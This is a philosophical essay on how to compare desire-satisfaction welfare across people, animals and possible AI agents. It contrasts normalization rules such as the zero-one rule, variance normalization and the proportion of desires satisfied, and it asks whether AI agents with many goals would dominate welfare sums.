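Economists usually describe people by their preferences, which are relations between options. Suppose a woman would rather be a pilot than a teacher, and a teacher than a bookkeeper. She is also indifferent between becoming a teacher for certain and taking a gamble with a 60% chance of becoming a pilot and a 40% chance of becoming a bookkeeper. If we score being a bookkeeper at 0 and being a pilot at 100, being a teacher must score 60. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles are consistent in certain ways has a "utility function", which scores outcomes so that the person prefers gambles with higher expected scores.

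The numbers are partly arbitrary. Scores of 0, 0.6 and 1 fit her preferences equally well, and so do −40, 20 and 60. In general, if a function u represents someone's preferences, so does

au + b

for any positive a and any b. The choice of a sets the size of the unit, and b sets the zero point. Her preferences do determine that the step from bookkeeping to teaching is one and a half times the step from teaching to flying, since every version of the numbers gives that ratio. They don't determine how either step compares with a step on somebody else's scale. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, give the example of Alice, who is choosing between coffee and tea, and Bob, who is choosing between beer and vodka. Their utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that the difference is twice as great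 for Alice as for Bob.

For a fixed group of people, changing b can affect who counts as better off but not which option has the highest total, because it adds the same amount to every option. Changing a can affect both.

Greaves and Lederman point out that Emily's preferences give one ranking of all possible states of affairs and Faruk's give another, and nothing in either ranking obviously links a place in hers to a place in his. Yet some comparisons are plainly true. If Donald gives $5 towards a mosquito net for a child in a malarial region, he loses far less than the child can expect to gain. A theory of welfare that can't make sense of this is implausible, and no sane approach to public policy could use it.

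Theorists took up preferences because simply counting satisfied desires, or taking the percentage satisfied, treats getting a good job and getting a new bicycle as equal benefits. Ranking the job without the bicycle above the bicycle without the job avoids this mistake and doesn't require measuring how strong each desire is.

The economist John Harsanyi tried to link people's rankings through "extended preferences", which are preferences about being one person in one situation or another person in another. Makena might prefer being herself and eating meat to being Laurence, with Laurence's tastes, and eating fish. Such a preference compares two people. But suppose Olga prefers her own life to Neil's, and Neil prefers his own. The theory could treat their lives as incomparable, but such disagreements are so common that it would then permit very few comparisons. It could instead hold that at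 least one of them is irrational. Greaves and Lederman think this answer is circular, because a preference would be rational if it matched the facts about who is better off, and those facts would depend on rational preferences.

Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, raises a simpler objection to the same programme, which is that whether Ira is better off than Jill should not depend on bystanders' preferences. If a bystander would rather be Ira because she thinks he is better off, her judgement explains her preference, so the preference can't make the judgement true.

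### Do desires supply the unit?

In his 2019 paper, Barrett argues that this conceptual problem arises only for preferences, since a desire has a strength of its own. He also argues that none of the existing solutions for preferences explains how to compare people objectively. He thinks we can make a limited range of objective comparisons of desire satisfaction and sees reasons to hope for a wider range, but he says the topic needs more research.

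Greaves and Lederman sketch a similar "primitivist" view, which takes it as a basic fact that one person wants something more strongly than another does. People do say that one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another child does. Perhaps they mean that the first child prefers having the scoop to not having it by a wider margin. But that would require comparing the two children's margins, which an ordinary preference ranking doesn't allow.

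Barrett seems right that desires are easier to compare across agents than preferences are. But each desire can have a strength of its own without there being a common unit for those strengths. The price of a coat in yen doesn't depend on what other coats cost, but we still can't add it to a price in pounds without an exchange rate. For desires, the rate would have to come from something like how firmly a desire holds the agent's attention, how much she would feel on getting or losing what she wants, or how much effort she would make to get it. Among humans, these signs probably agree well enough for many purposes. They are less helpful if attention or feeling can be measured only against each agent's own maximum, and the problem grows as the agents become less alike.

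We can calculate the proportion satisfied, P, without an exchange rate between different people's units of desire strength, because the unit cancels when we divide S by D. So someone who doubts that strengths are comparable between people has a reason to favor P. But being able to calculate P for everyone doesn't show that people with the same P are equally well off.

### The zero-one rule

A normalization rescales each agent's scores by a rule so that different agents can be put on one scale. The best-known example is the zero-one rule, which gives everyone's worst outcome 0 and everyone's best outcome 1:

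(u − worst)/(best − worst)

The arbitrary a and b drop out. The woman who becomes a teacher scores 0.6 on any version of her utility function.

Hausman argues that preference theorists are committed to this rule whatever they think about fairness, although most people who discuss it treat it as a way of being fair. If Ira and Jill are both at the bottom of their rankings, neither has any preference satisfied, so neither can have less preference satisfaction than the other. Anyone who thinks that Jill might still be worse off than Ira must have some other notion of welfare in mind.

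Hausman also argues from a change in preferences. Suppose Ira and Jill are both at the top of their rankings and someone claims that Ira is better off. Jill's preferences then change to match Ira's, and she remains at the top. Her preferences are fully satisfied both before and after the change, so her welfare hasn't changed. But she now has the same fully satisfied preferences as Ira, so she must be as well off as he is, which means her welfare has risen if he was better off before. Hausman concludes from this contradiction that people at the top of their rankings must be equally well off.

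The rule requires that we can measure how strong a person's preferences are relative to each other, and that the scale has a top and a bottom. If it has neither, there is no finite range to divide by. If preferences only rank outcomes, Hausman thinks we can compare people only when they are at the very top or the very bottom. Greaves and Lederman mention a "structuralist" approach that counts how many outcomes a person ranks below her own, but the number of outcomes depends on how finely we describe them, and there are infinitely many once we include gambles.

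Hausman does not recommend the zero-one rule. He thinks it gives ethically unacceptable results, and that a theory of welfare committed to it should be abandoned. Weintraub, in a 1996 critical note on Hausman's paper, argues that his case for the rule fails. She adds that his assumption that a theory of welfare must permit ethically acceptable comparisons also counts against other plausible conceptions of the good. MacAskill and colleagues reply briefly that there are other ways to normalize. This is true, but it doesn't answer Hausman's argument, since he could say that the other methods measure something besides how far preferences are satisfied.

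### Imagining something better

The standard objection to the zero-one rule concerns people whose idea of the best outcome changes. Suppose the worst outcome a woman can imagine is worth 0 to her, the best is worth 100, and her actual life is worth 60, so her score is 0.6. Then she imagines an outcome worth 200. Her life hasn't changed, but her score falls to 60/200, or 0.3. If she had instead imagined a torment worth −100, her score would have risen to 160/200, or 0.8.

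Her unit also shrinks. A holiday worth 10 points used to add 0.1 to her score and now adds 0.05, so it counts for half as much in any sum across people, although she would enjoy it no less. Hausman accepts that, on his rule, people good at imagining bliss come out worse off and people good at imagining misery come out better off. He blames this on the preference theory, or on using people's actual preferences, rather than on his account of how to compare them.

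We could set the ends of the scale by what is possible instead of by what someone has imagined. That would stop daydreams from affecting welfare, but everyone's score would then depend on remote possibilities. If there is no best possible outcome, the rule gives no score.

The rule also creates an incentive problem when a group uses it to make decisions. *Comparing utilities* notes that the best strategy is to report every outcome above some threshold as perfect and every outcome below it as worthless. The aspiring pilot could report teaching as 1 instead of 0.6 to gain more influence over whether she becomes a teacher or a bookkeeper. If she couldn't lie about her preferences, she would have a reason to acquire extreme ones.

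### The proportion satisfied is also a normalization

If a person's desires can all be satisfied together or all frustrated together, her satisfied sum runs from 0 to D. Applying the zero-one rule to it gives

(S − 0)/(D − 0) = P

Her net sum runs from −D to D, and applying the rule to that gives

(N + D)/2D = P

since N = 2S − D. So the two sums, which disagree about whether frustrated desires are bad, become the same measure once we put everyone's best and worst at the same two points.

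This helps to explain why P gives Bill and Eve the same score, since both are at the top of their own scales. Hausman's argument for treating people at the top alike is less persuasive here, though, because a defender of S can point out that Bill has more satisfied desire. At the bottom, S matches Hausman's view, because Bill and Eve would both score 0 if neither had anything they wanted.

P and the zero-one rule give different scores when someone's desires can't all be satisfied together. Suppose Ines has only two desires, to live in Lisbon all year and to live in Oslo all year, and they are equally strong. If she lives in Lisbon all year, she is at the top of her ranking, so the zero-one rule gives her 1, but P is only ½. P seems the better guide to how she is doing, since she still lacks something she wants.

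Desires that could not fail to be satisfied make the opposite difference. Recall the woman with 5 of 10 desires satisfied who acquires 90 more, and suppose that the new ones are all for mathematical truths. P jumps from 0.5 to 0.95. But the new desires add 90 to her worst outcome as well as to her best, so the zero-one rule gives her

(95 − 90)/(100 − 90) = 0.5

and she has gained nothing. This is a tidy answer to Hemmerich's example of Euler's identity. It does less for Gertrude, who wants to have lived past 70, because there are possible outcomes in which she died at 60, and so the desire still counts unless we leave those outcomes off the scale.

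P also gives better results when people imagine things. If the woman at 60 out of 100 imagines a splendid life without wanting it, her desires and P don't change. If she comes to want it with strength 100, the total strength of her desires rises to 200 and P falls from 0.6 to 0.3, just as it does on the zero-one rule. The fall is easier to accept here because she lacks something she badly wants. The satisfied sum stays at 60, but the net sum also falls, from 20 to −80.

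### Variance normalization

The zero-one rule uses only the two ends of a person's scale. Suppose two people rate the same ten outcomes. The first rates five of them at 0 and five at 1. The second rates one at 0, eight at 0.5 and one at 1. Both sets of ratings already run from 0 to 1, so the rule doesn't change them. In a choice between two of these outcomes, the first person has either nothing or the full scale at stake, while the second usually has nothing or half of it.

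MacAskill and colleagues are mainly interested in a parallel problem about moral theories. In their example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confident in a theory that forbids lying absolutely. A murderer comes to the door, and she could save her family by lying. Under the zero-one rule, lying is as bad in the second theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is in the first. She should therefore tell the truth, even if her confidence in the second theory were only one in a hundred million.

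They prefer to rescale every function to have the same variance, the average squared distance of its scores from their mean. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is 0.5 for the first person above and about 0.22 for the second. Variance normalization therefore increases the weight of the second person's differences, relative to the first person's, by a factor of about 2.2.

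They argue for this from a principle of "equal say", which holds that theories or people with equal weight should have equal influence on the decision. Someone who is indifferent between all the options has no influence. If there are n options, we can represent any utility function as a point in n-dimensional space, and the functions of wholly indifferent people lie along a single line. The further a point is from that line, the more influence it has, and its distance is proportional to the standard deviation of its utilities, so equal say requires equal variance.

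This argument depends on measuring distance in the ordinary way. If we measured it by the largest difference on any one option, the same argument would support the zero-one rule. A second argument, based on the idea of voting power, also supports variance if we consider both how often a little extra weight changes the decision and how much that change matters to the person given the extra weight.

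We can apply the method to desires if we make some assumption about how likely each is to be satisfied. Suppose an agent has n desires of strength 1 and each has an even chance, independently of the others. The satisfied sum then has a mean of n/2 and a standard deviation of √n/2. Measured from the mean in standard deviations, the agent's score is

(S − n/2)/(√n/2) = N/√n

This is the power rule N/Dᵃ with a = 0.5. So that exponent does have a rationale, but it comes from the idea of equal influence rather than of getting what one wants. The table shows the value of satisfying one more desire for Ines, who has 10 desires, and for Omar, who has 60.

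| Measure | Ines | Omar | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied sum | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance normalization | 0.63 | 0.26 | 2.4 |
| Proportion satisfied | 0.10 | 0.017 | 6 |

Variance normalization, unlike P, is sensitive to the assumed chances. If each of Ines's desires had a 90% chance of being satisfied, the standard deviation of her sum would fall from 1.58 to 0.95, and each satisfaction would count for about two thirds more. It is hard to see why her desires should matter more just because she can usually expect to get what she wants. Adding exact copies of an option can also change the result of variance normalization, but not that of the zero-one rule, as *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* records. For example, the standard deviation is 0.5 with one outcome at 0 and one at 1, but 0.3 if we list the first outcome nine times.

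MacAskill and colleagues deal with this by weighting the options by how likely the decision-maker would consider them before having any evidence. They also normalize across all the decisions someone might face. Any method that normalizes separately within each decision can recommend A over B, B over C, and C over A.

MacAskill and colleagues distinguish three possible aims for such a method. It could measure how two people's utilities really compare. It could combine utilities that differ in size fairly, so that one person's extremely strong preferences don't dominate. Or it could provide an equitable compromise where there is no fact about how the utilities compare. They don't choose between these aims, and in the case of moral theories they disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on the first. But a theory of welfare needs the first. We might give Ines and Omar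 equal influence over a shared decision, as we give them one vote each, while believing that one of them has much more at stake.

### Thermostats, feelings and bargaining power

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) raise three objections to methods that give every agent an equal say. These methods ignore how complex a mind is, so a digital thermostat might get the same weight as a person. They also ignore the emotional quality that people ordinarily use to judge how strong a desire is. Finally, self-interested parties may not accept them as a basis for cooperation, because powerful agents who could do well on their own get no more weight than agents who could not.

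The thermostat objection applies to P as much as to variance normalization. If a thermostat counts as desiring that the room be at 20 degrees, then its P is 1 whenever the room is at 20 degrees. A desire theorist will reply that a thermostat has no desires in the relevant sense, and Heathwood's requirement that desires involve real attraction would exclude it. But some creatures presumably barely meet that requirement, and if such a creature has only one faint desire, its P is 1 when that desire is satisfied and 0 when it isn't.

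The objection about feeling also applies to P, which ignores how strong an agent's desires are overall. We could keep some of this information by dividing S by the number of desires instead of by their total strength. Someone whose desires were all satisfied would then score the average strength of those desires, so intense people could score higher than lukewarm ones, but having many desires would give no advantage. This would again require a common unit of strength, and it would make scores depend even more on how we count desires. Splitting one strong desire into two weaker ones would lower its owner's score, and would halve it if she had no other desires.

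The point about bargaining seems less relevant to measuring welfare. It may give powerful parties a good reason to reject a rule for dividing resources, but how well someone's life is going doesn't depend on what she could extract from others. Shulman and Bostrom themselves worry that setting weights by bargaining power comes close to "might makes right", and they note that it gives no guidance to people who want to help the vulnerable.

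### Equal capacities or different ranges?

A simple creature can score 1, and whether that matters depends on whether all beings have the same capacity for welfare. The philosopher Tatjana Višak has argued that animals do. Fischer and Sebo (2023), in *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons*, point out that equal capacity would remove one variable from comparisons between species. We would need to know only how well each animal was doing by its own standard.

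They doubt that we are entitled to assume that all subjects have the same capacity for welfare. On the simplest model, every subject's worst state is −1 and its best is 1. But some subjects may be capable of more intense experiences than others, and anything else that contributes to welfare may vary too. They illustrate this with an elephant whose welfare runs from −0.9 to 0.9 and an ant whose welfare runs from −0.009 to 0.009. If the elephant is 10% as badly off as it could be and the ant is 50% as badly off as it could be, the elephant is at −0.09 and the ant at −0.0045, so the elephant is worse off. If both ranges ran from −1 to 1, the elephant would be at −0.1 and the ant at −0.5, so the ant would be much worse off. The numbers are made up, but the example shows that who most needs help can depend on what we assume about capacities.

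The same issue came up in a discussion of Hausman's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter rejected the zero-one rule because it implies that taking a bacterium from its worst state to its best would be as good as doing the same for a human being. Another replied that this follows only if bacteria have morally relevant preferences. That reply is fair about bacteria, but if ants want things, someone who accepts equal capacities still has to say that a fully satisfied ant is as well off as a fully satisfied human being.

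The claim that a fully satisfied ant and a fully satisfied human being are equally well off may be less absurd than it sounds. Neither lacks anything it wants, and the human being's extra possibilities are no use to an ant that has no interest in them. We could also hold that the two are equally well off but that the human being's welfare matters more morally. Still, most people would think that a human being loses much more than an ant by going from complete satisfaction to complete frustration, and that the reason is how much the human being cares.

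We can make the disagreement more precise by giving each agent a weight, w, for its capacity. On a scale that puts a half-satisfied agent at 0, its welfare is

w(2P − 1)

If all agents have the same capacity for welfare, w is 1 for everyone, and 1 is a real limit on how well off anyone can be. If capacities differ, each agent has its own limit, and capping everyone at 1 hides the differences. The net sum sets w equal to an agent's stock of desire, while variance normalization, on the assumptions above, sets w equal to the square root of that stock. Adding up desires across agents therefore implies that an agent's capacity for welfare grows in proportion to how much it wants.

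Fischer and Sebo's argument doesn't particularly support that claim. An elephant could have a wider range than an ant because it feels more intensely, while two elephants could have the same range even if one wants twice as many things. A theorist could accept different ranges for different kinds of mind and still use the proportion satisfied within each kind. Bill and Eve would then be equally well off, as they are on P. But so would Mark, if depression leaves his capacity for welfare intact, so weighting by capacity would not answer the objection from depression. If depression reduces his capacity, we need to know what that capacity consists in, and obvious candidates are how many things he can still care about and how strongly.

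For AI systems, we would have very little evidence for estimating w. Fischer and Sebo explain that comparisons between animals rely on observable proxies for welfare, such as how much information a brain can process, and that these are reasonable because animals have similar origins and nervous systems. The same amount of processing in a silicon system might correspond to much more welfare, much less, or none. They think comparisons with AI systems may still be tractable, and that theories based on motivation may make them easier than theories based on experience, because some of what matters would then be observable. An agent's behaviour may reveal what it is trying to do and which goals it prioritises. That could be enough to estimate P, because P uses only the relative strengths of one agent's desires, but it would not determine w.

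Even if all agents had equal capacities, some could still be what Shulman and Bostrom call super-beneficiaries, beings that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. An agent that can't exceed 1 might still need very few resources to reach it.

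## Agents with vastly different numbers of desires

Capping each agent's score does not settle how to divide resources, because the answer also depends on how many agents there are and how we combine their scores. Suppose desire strengths are comparable across agents and every desire has a strength of 1. A foundation can spend a fixed budget on a person with 60 of 100 desires satisfied, a goal-rich agent with 6,000 of 10,000 satisfied, or a group of a hundred agents that each have a single, unsatisfied desire. The budget would satisfy 10 more of the person's desires, 500 more of the goal-rich agent's, or all hundred of the group's.

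We could add up everyone's net sums, add up everyone's proportions, or pool all the desires and calculate one proportion for the whole collection.

| Who gets the budget | Desires satisfied | Gain in the sum of net sums | Gain in the sum of proportions | Gain in the pooled proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person | 10 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| The goal-rich agent | 500 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.049 |
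| The hundred single-goal agents | 100 | 200 | 100 | 0.010 |

On the net sum, each newly satisfied desire adds 2 to the total no matter whose it is, so the goal-rich agent gains the most by far. It also gains the most on the satisfied sum, the measure Barrett defends, where the gains are 10, 500 and 100.

Adding up proportions puts the single-goal agents far ahead and the goal-rich agent last. Satisfying a desire raises its owner's P by 1/D, which is 1 for a single-goal agent, 0.01 for the person and 0.0001 for the goal-rich agent. If the foundation gave the person and the goal-rich agent all 4,040 things they lack, the sum of proportions would rise by 0.8. Giving one single-goal agent the one thing it wants would raise the sum by 1, even though, by assumption, that agent's desire is no stronger than any of the person's hundred desires.

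The pooled proportion again favours the goal-rich agent. The 102 agents have 10,200 desires in total, and none of the options changes that number, so pooling always ranks the options in the same order as the sums do. The pooled proportion is in effect P for an imaginary agent who holds everybody's desires. It can differ greatly from the average of the individual proportions. Before the foundation spends anything, about 59% of all desires are satisfied, but that average is only about 1%. Helping the single-goal agents raises the pooled proportion to 60% and the average to 99%.

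### What a long list of desires contributes

The goal-rich agent's advantage on the net sum depends on the budget as well as on its 10,000 desires. If the same money satisfied ten desires whoever received it, the total would rise by 20 in every case, and the net sum would give no reason to prefer the goal-rich agent. Each newly satisfied desire adds the same amount however many desires an agent has, but having more desires allows a larger total gain. The person can gain at most 80, by getting the 40 things she lacks, while the goal-rich agent can gain 8,000.

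On the sum of proportions, spending the budget on the goal-rich agent can do as much good as spending it on the person only if the agent's desires are much cheaper to satisfy, because satisfying 1,000 of them does as much good as satisfying ten of hers. Spending it on the goal-rich agent could never do as much good as spending it on the hundred single-goal agents, because the goal-rich agent's P can rise by only 0.4.

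The compromises between sum and proportion don't help the person much. Under the power rule N/Dᵃ, the single-goal agents outscore the goal-rich agent once a is above about 0.17, but the person does so only once a is above about 0.85. Under the bounded rule N/(D + c), the goal-rich agent comes first only if c is above about 2,500, and the person outscores it only if c is below about 102. Neither rule puts the person first, because the single-goal agents would get ten times as many satisfied desires as she would, and each satisfied desire counts at least as much for them as for her.

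### One agent or a crowd

Shulman and Bostrom connect super-beneficiaries with Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. They also cite Parfit's observation that it is hard to imagine a life millions of times as much worth living as the best human life, but easy to imagine a population millions of times as large. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that they conflate these two possibilities. A super-beneficiary is by definition a single being, but Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to be super-beneficiaries partly because there may be so many of them.

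The net sum makes Parfit's first possibility easy to imagine after all, since a life a million times as good as Eve's needs only ten million satisfied desires. P rules out such a life because no life can score above 1. Neither rule limits what a large enough crowd can outweigh, but the size of the crowd needed differs. Suppose one person goes from having none of her 100 desires satisfied to having all of them. On the net sum, a hundred single-goal agents who each go from unsatisfied to satisfied match her gain, while on the sum of proportions one such agent is enough.

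A crowd of this kind might also be very easy to satisfy. One of Shulman and Bostrom's examples of an easily satisfied preference is that a particular red button be pressed at least once. If all hundred single-goal agents want the same button pressed, a single press raises the sum of proportions by 100. Satisfying every existing desire of 99 human beings would raise it by at most 99. The press also adds 200 to the sum of net sums, as much as satisfying 100 of one person's unsatisfied desires, so the comparison is not a strong argument for the net sum. With a million such agents, both rules would rank pressing the button above almost anything the foundation could do for a small town.

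Wanting a button pressed may not be the sort of desire that contributes to welfare, but Shulman and Bostrom think designers could meet most of the usual requirements, for example by giving a digital mind a second-order desire to have the preference and a disposition to feel joy when it is satisfied. The figures would also be the same for a hundred agents that each want one conversation with a friend.

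### Splitting and merging agents

The sum of proportions depends heavily on how many agents we think there are. Suppose the foundation learns that what it took to be one goal-rich agent is really a hundred agents, each with 60 of 100 goals satisfied. Each has a net sum of 20, so the total is still 2,000. But each has a P of 0.6, so the sum of proportions rises from 0.6 to 60, although no more goals have been satisfied.

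| How we count the goal-rich agent | Sum of net sums | Sum of proportions | What the budget adds to the sum of proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with 10,000 goals | 2,000 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| 100 agents with 100 goals each | 2,000 | 60 | 5 |
| 10,000 agents with one goal each | 2,000 | 6,000 | 500 |

Recounting the agents can change who should get the money. The goal-rich agent comes last if it counts as one agent. If it counts as a hundred, it ranks above the person, whose gain is 0.10, and if it counts as ten thousand, it also ranks above the original single-goal agents, whose gain is 100. Merging agents reduces the gain. If the hundred single-goal agents are really one agent with a hundred frustrated desires, satisfying them all adds 1 to the sum of proportions instead of 100.

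The average of the agents' proportions can depend on how we divide the goal-rich agent. It stays at 0.6 if we split the agent into equal parts, but unequal parts can change it. If each of the 6,000 satisfied goals belongs to a separate agent and all 4,000 frustrated ones belong to a single further agent, the average is 6,000/6,001, which is almost perfect. If one agent has all the satisfied goals and each frustrated goal belongs to an agent of its own, the average is 1/4,001. The pooled proportion is 0.6 in every case.

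The effect of splitting an agent also depends on where we put the zero point. Splitting an agent with 4,000 of 10,000 goals satisfied into a hundred equal agents raises the total from 0.4 to 40 if P runs from 0 to 1, but lowers it from −0.2 to −20 if we rescale P to run from −1 to 1. So anyone who adds up proportions must know whether an agent with 40% of what it wants has a good life or a bad one before saying whether a hundred such agents are better than one.

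This sensitivity is not obviously a fault. It is natural to think that more is at stake with a hundred lives than with one. The net sum implies that replacing a hundred people with a single being that has all their desires, satisfied to the same degree, would involve no loss of welfare. Many people would find that hard to accept, and critics of utilitarianism have long complained that it ignores the boundaries between people in this way. But the sum of proportions depends heavily on those boundaries, which is a problem when they are unclear. They are nearly always clear for human beings but may be much less so for artificial agents, particularly where one system can be copied.

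### A bee in a meadow

The net sum has a similar weakness with the number of desires. Rethink Priorities' *Comparisons of capacity for welfare and moral status across species* raises this when discussing whether humans have a greater capacity for welfare than other animals because their desires are, in the philosopher Roger Crisp's words, "more numerous and more complex". One reply is that an animal needn't be sophisticated to have many desires. A honey bee might strongly want to visit each particular flower in a meadow, which would give it a great many desires of a single type.

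If the meadow has 10,000 flowers and the bee has visited 6,000, we could count one desire per flower, which makes the bee the goal-rich agent. Its net sum is then 6,000 − 4,000 = 2,000, a hundred times the person's. We could equally say that the bee has one desire of strength 1, to visit the flowers in the meadow, and that this desire is 60% satisfied. Its net sum is then 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, a hundredth of the person's. The bee's P is 0.6 on either description.

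So when we add up scores across agents, we need a reliable way of counting desires if we use the net sum, or of counting agents if we use the sum of proportions. Neither is trivial, but counting agents is usually easier among animals. P can also depend on how we count desires, as it did for Omar, but it stays the same in the bee's case because the new description merges satisfied and frustrated desires at the same rate.

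Dividing the strength of the bee's one desire among the flowers would keep its net sum at 0.2, but that assumes we already know how strong the whole desire is. Rethink Priorities also suggests that a praying mantis's desire to mate might be stronger than any desire a human being ever has. If its strength were 10,000, satisfying it would give the mantis a higher net sum than the goal-rich agent has. Satisfying one very strong desire can therefore raise the net sum as much as satisfying many weaker ones. The organisation concludes that desire theories need not give human beings a greater capacity for welfare than other animals, although it thinks the number, strength and complexity of desires probably do vary between species. That seems fair, and it means the net sum provides no simple rule for comparing a bee with a person.

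### Who is worse off?

So far the question has been who would gain most. Many people also think we should give some priority to those who are badly off. Fischer and Sebo note that anyone who accepts a duty to benefit the least well off must compare welfare levels to identify them.

Suppose a different goal-rich agent has 4,000 of 10,000 desires satisfied, and a different person has 10 of 100.

| | Satisfied | Frustrated | S | N | P | Anti-frustrationism |
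|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-rich agent | 4,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 | −2,000 | 0.40 | −6,000 |
| Person | 10 | 90 | 10 | −80 | 0.10 | −90 |

The goal-rich agent is far worse off than the person under the net sum, and also worse off under anti-frustrationism. Under P and the satisfied sum, the person is worse off.

P's verdict seems better here, because the person has almost nothing she wants, while the other agent has a good deal of what it wants. The rule that subtracts only a fraction k of each frustrated desire supports this. It makes the goal-rich agent worse off only if k is above about 0.68, and the penalties that fitted the judgements about Will and Steve ranged from one ninth to 0.55. But someone who sees each frustrated desire as a separate misfortune could reasonably insist that 6,000 misfortunes are worse than 90, even alongside 4,000 satisfactions.

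The net sum also makes "worst off" a very unstable label for agents that have many desires and about half of them satisfied. A person with 100 desires must have a net sum between −100 and 100. An agent with 10,000 desires falls below that range when fewer than 4,950 of them are satisfied, and rises above it when more than 5,050 are. It is therefore nearly always worse off or better off than any such person could be, and satisfying just over 1% more of its desires can move it from worse off to better off. For an agent with a million desires, about a hundredth of 1% is enough.

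N and P still agree about many comparisons. Since N = D(2P − 1), an agent has a negative net sum exactly when less than half of its total desire is satisfied. If one agent is below that point and another above it, both rules rank the first as worse off, however many desires each has. Fischer and Sebo suggest that a comparison can be useful even if it covers only whether a being's welfare is positive or negative, and not how intense its states are. Such a comparison would often identify the worse-off agent here. It fails when both agents are doing well or both badly, and anyone applying a policy of helping the worst off will often have to choose among agents who are all doing badly.

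### Contented mice and long-lived elves

If agents with few desires have lower scores, giving priority to the worst off may mean helping agents that lack nothing. Crummett (2021), in *Humans, Elves, and Greenland Sharks*, discusses a related argument by Shelly Kagan about animals. Kagan thinks that people normally have far more welfare than mice, because human lives contain many goods that a mouse's life lacks. If mice and people have equal moral status, equality and priority for the worst off seem to imply that this gap is a serious wrong, and that we should do things like leave expensive cheese out for mice. Kagan finds this absurd and concludes that mice have a lower moral status. He would lower the level of welfare that counts as enough for a mouse, and adjust other principles of distribution similarly.

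A defender of P can avoid the problem at an earlier step, at least for contented mice. Suppose a mouse has 20 desires, all satisfied, and a person has 80 of 100 satisfied. On the net sum, the mouse scores 20 and the person 60, so the mouse is worse off. But since the mouse already has everything it wants, the only way to raise its score is to give it new desires and satisfy them, and it would be strange if we owed it that. On P, the mouse scores 1 and the person 0.8, so the person is worse off and any priority goes to them.

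Crummett doesn't think that equal status would require large transfers to mice in practice, because the worst-off humans may be worse off than the worst-off animals, and we can usually do much more for a human than for a mouse. Crummett's main reply, though, is that Kagan's reasoning raises the same problem for Kagan's own view. In fantasy stories, elves have roughly the same mental capacities as humans but live many times longer. On Kagan's view, elves and humans should therefore have roughly the same moral status, and humans are much worse off. Yet readers of these stories don't conclude that society should heavily favour humans to make up for their short lives.

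P could explain that reaction, since an elf who lives ten times as long as a human being can have ten times as many satisfied desires without having a higher proportion satisfied. Crummett instead attributes the reaction to our tendency to discount inequalities that nature causes. If elves lived longer only because society gave them resources that it denied to human beings, readers would object strongly, even though the proportions could be the same. Similarly, if one group of children had an education that awakened hundreds of interests and another group was taught to want very little, both might grow up with 80% of their desires satisfied. P implies that there is no inequality between the groups, although there clearly is one. S and N imply that there is, which is an advantage in this case.

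### Priority in practice

In the foundation's original choice, the goal-rich agent is by far the best off, with a net sum of 2,000, so giving extra weight to the worse off weakens its claim. To change the choice, the extra weight would have to be large. A benefit to the single-goal agents would need to count more than five times as much as an equal benefit to the goal-rich agent, and a benefit to the person more than fifty times as much. Once fewer than half of the goal-rich agent's desires are satisfied, however, its net sum is negative, and priority for the worst off strengthens its claim.

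A less expected result is that strict priority, which always helps whoever is currently worst off, can direct most of the help to the goal-rich agent on either measure. Suppose the goal-rich agent has 4,000 of 10,000 desires satisfied, the person has 10 of 100, and every desire costs the same to satisfy. On the net sum, the goal-rich agent needs 960 more desires satisfied to reach the person's level of −80, and then the two take turns. On P, the person gets the first 30, which brings her up to 0.4. After that, keeping the proportions equal requires satisfying a hundred of the goal-rich agent's desires for every one of hers.

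| Desires the budget can satisfy | Strict priority by N | Strict priority by P |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 for the goal-rich agent, none for the person | None for the goal-rich agent, 30 for the person |
| 1,040 | 1,000 and 40 | 1,000 and 40 |
| 2,000 | 1,910 and 90 | About 1,950 and 50 |

The two policies give the same result at a budget of 1,040, where both agents have half of what they want. With a larger budget, the person does better under the net sum and ends up with everything she wants. This is because once both agents are more than half satisfied, the net sum counts her as the worse off of the two whenever their proportions are equal. She does better under P when the budget is small, but at a budget of 2,000 P leaves her without about 40 of the things she wants, so that an agent with a hundred times as many desires can have the same proportion satisfied.

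## Would AI agents with many goals dominate?

The goal-rich agent has so far been an invented figure with 10,000 desires. Software might one day have many more than that, and adding up desires then seems to imply that AI agents should get most of what there is to distribute. The argument has five premises:

1. Some AI agents have desires that count towards welfare.
2. They can have far more of these desires than any human being.
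3. Their desires are about as strong as human desires.
4. An agent's welfare is a sum over its desires.
5. Resources should go wherever they would produce the most welfare.

It also assumes that an AI agent's desires cost no more to satisfy than a person's.

### Do AI agents have desires that count?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that some existing AI systems have desires. They discuss "language agents", which combine a large language model with a program that stores observations, goals and plans as text and feeds them back to the model when it selects an action. One such agent, in a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023, started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met and invited every other resident, asked what they would like to do and adjusted its plans to their answers.

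On most theories of desire, this agent wanted to hold a party. Some philosophers think that wanting something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and the agent had that disposition. Others think that an agent has whatever desires best explain its behaviour, and all those conversations are hard to explain without mentioning the party. A third group thinks that a desire requires an internal representation that causes the behaviour, and the agent had a sentence about the party in its memory. The clearest exceptions are theories on which wanting something involves being disposed to take conscious pleasure in it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are more cautious about language models on their own, which may not have stable enough desires to count as agents.

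They also consider a novelist who gives her characters detailed desires and works out step by step what each would do. They deny that the characters want anything, because the novelist's thoughts about the characters explain their actions, much as a puppeteer's thoughts explain a marionette's movements. But a language model playing a resident of the town may be in the novelist's position. If the model has beliefs about what the resident would do next, and these explain what the resident does, then by the same test the resident has no desires of its own. This would weaken the case that language agents have desires as the models inside them get better at reasoning about the characters they play.

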